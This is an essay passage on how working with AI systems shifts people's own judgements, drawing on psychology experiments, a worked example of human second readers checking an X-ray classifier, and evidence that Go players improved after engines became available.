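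None of these experiments used a machine. In the closest one, 201 people rated their own physical traits and those of the Empire State Building, such as how clean or symmetrical it was. Their ratings of themselves moved about 0.9 points closer to the building, compared with 2.2 points closer to a similar friend. So the effect doesn't require a target with a mind, but it seems to be weaker without one. *Simulation Requires Activation of Self-Knowledge to Change Self-Concept* (Schneider, Rubin-McGregor and colleagues, 2024) also reports larger changes when people imagined someone similar to themselves, and smaller ones among older adults, who are less likely to draw on self-knowledge when they imagine others.

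If this mechanism applies to machines, the people most at risk would be those who think of a machine as a mind like their own and use their own perception to imagine what it sees. Programmers who trace code line by line would be at less risk, because the rules of a programming language have little to do with how programmers see themselves. This would fit Papert's claim that deliberately thinking like a computer protects people from thinking mechanically in general. But Meyer and colleagues measured effects on how people described themselves and their memories, and these may not extend to how people label X-rays.

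The mechanism also doesn't explain the experiments with faces and tissue samples very well. In another study by Meyer and colleagues, 168 people imagined a stranger's feelings about some events, but for other events they only marked an answer the stranger had supposedly given. Their own ratings moved toward the stranger's when they had imagined the stranger's feelings, and slightly away when they had only marked the answer. Glickman and Sharot's participants, like Vicente and Matute's, saw the network's answers and didn't have to imagine them. They probably treated those answers as information about what was correct, which would also explain why people who believed the answers came from an AI shifted more.

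Imagining could matter more when people must predict a machine's answer before they see it, as in the baseball experiment. Researchers could test this with the tissue samples by having one group predict each of the AI's labels while another group only looks at them. If the first group repeated more of the AI's errors once they were working without it, the act of predicting its labels would itself have made their judgements worse.

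### A second checker with the same blind spots

When a person's job is to catch a machine's mistakes, they can catch fewer of them if their own judgements move toward the machine's. Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 X-rays into healthy and diseased and gets 100 wrong. A human checker labels the same X-rays separately, and a specialist, who is always right, decides whenever the two disagree. An error goes uncorrected only if the classifier and the checker both make it.

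| Checker | Checker's accuracy | Errors that get through | X-rays sent to the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated to the classifier's | 90% | 10 | 180 |
| Half of errors shared with the classifier | 90% | 50 | 100 |
| All errors shared with the classifier | 90% | 100 | 0 |
| Less accurate, errors unrelated | 80% | 20 | 260 |

The first three checkers are equally accurate, but the one who makes exactly the classifier's mistakes catches none of its 100 errors. A checker who makes twice as many mistakes, unrelated to the classifier's, catches 80 of them but creates more work for the specialist. A hospital that looked only at accuracy and the number of disagreements might prefer the checker who repeats the classifier's mistakes, because that checker seems reliable and never causes delay.

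Vicente and Matute's results show how far a short period of working with an AI can move people's judgements toward the AI's. In their second experiment, people who had always worked alone would have missed about 5% of the AI's errors, compared with 18% for those who had worked with it. In the third, people missed 33% after working with the AI. They would still have looked like good checkers, because they classified nearly all the other samples correctly and so would have been right about more than nine in ten of the original 60.

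### When the machine is better

Moving toward a machine's answers can also make people more accurate. If there are two possible labels and a person and a machine disagree, one of them must be right. Adopting the machine's answer then improves accuracy if the machine is right in more than half of the disagreements. In the tissue experiments, the AI was wrong in nearly all disagreements, because people could do the task almost perfectly by themselves. In the board game Go, the machine is usually right when it disagrees with a person.

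DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human player has reached 3,900 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their chances of beating one another, while the later AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. In the standard Elo formula, a player who is d points behind has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

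A human playing a program rated 1,285 points higher would win about one game in 1,600. When such a program disagrees with a player about a move, it is nearly always safe to assume the player is wrong.

Go players have since come to play more like the programs. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a comparison of the moves in 300 years of human games with those an engine similar to AlphaGo Zero would choose. Agreement rose steeply after 2017, when an engine of this kind became available to the public.

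Their play also improved. *Computers and chess masters* reports a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of players' moves had been fairly stable until the free engine appeared in early 2017. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by two points in less than two years, with younger players gaining the most. A natural experiment by Shin and colleagues suggests that the engine caused the improvement. Go players who could use it improved significantly, while those in the Korean army, who had no access to it, did not.

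Players did more than copy these engines. Shin and colleagues also found that players chose more novel moves after the engines appeared, and that greater novelty was associated with better play. In chess, *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* notes that grandmasters could apply strategic ideas extracted from an AI system after seeing only a few examples. It also calls games a rare example of machines shaping how people solve problems. Games have unusually clear goals, and a player who takes a bad idea from an engine will eventually lose games because of it, whereas Vicente and Matute's participants received no such correction.

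Much of what Go players did was deliberate study, so it is mostly learning. It is partly judgement shift too, for instance when a move has come to look natural without the player knowing why. Glickman and Sharot found that people's own estimates became more accurate just from seeing an accurate program's answers, which is clearer evidence that people can improve without studying.

Even a helpful shift can make someone worse at catching the machine's mistakes. Suppose a trainee is right about 90% of X-rays and a classifier about 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 X-rays, the classifier gets 50 wrong, and the trainee would catch 45 of these. If the trainee learns from the classifier until the two always agree, their accuracy rises to 95%, but they no longer catch any of its mistakes. This doesn't matter for a Go player who learns from an engine, because nobody relies on the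 player to correct it. It does matter for a hospital that employs the trainee as a second reader, because the trainee no longer provides an independent opinion.
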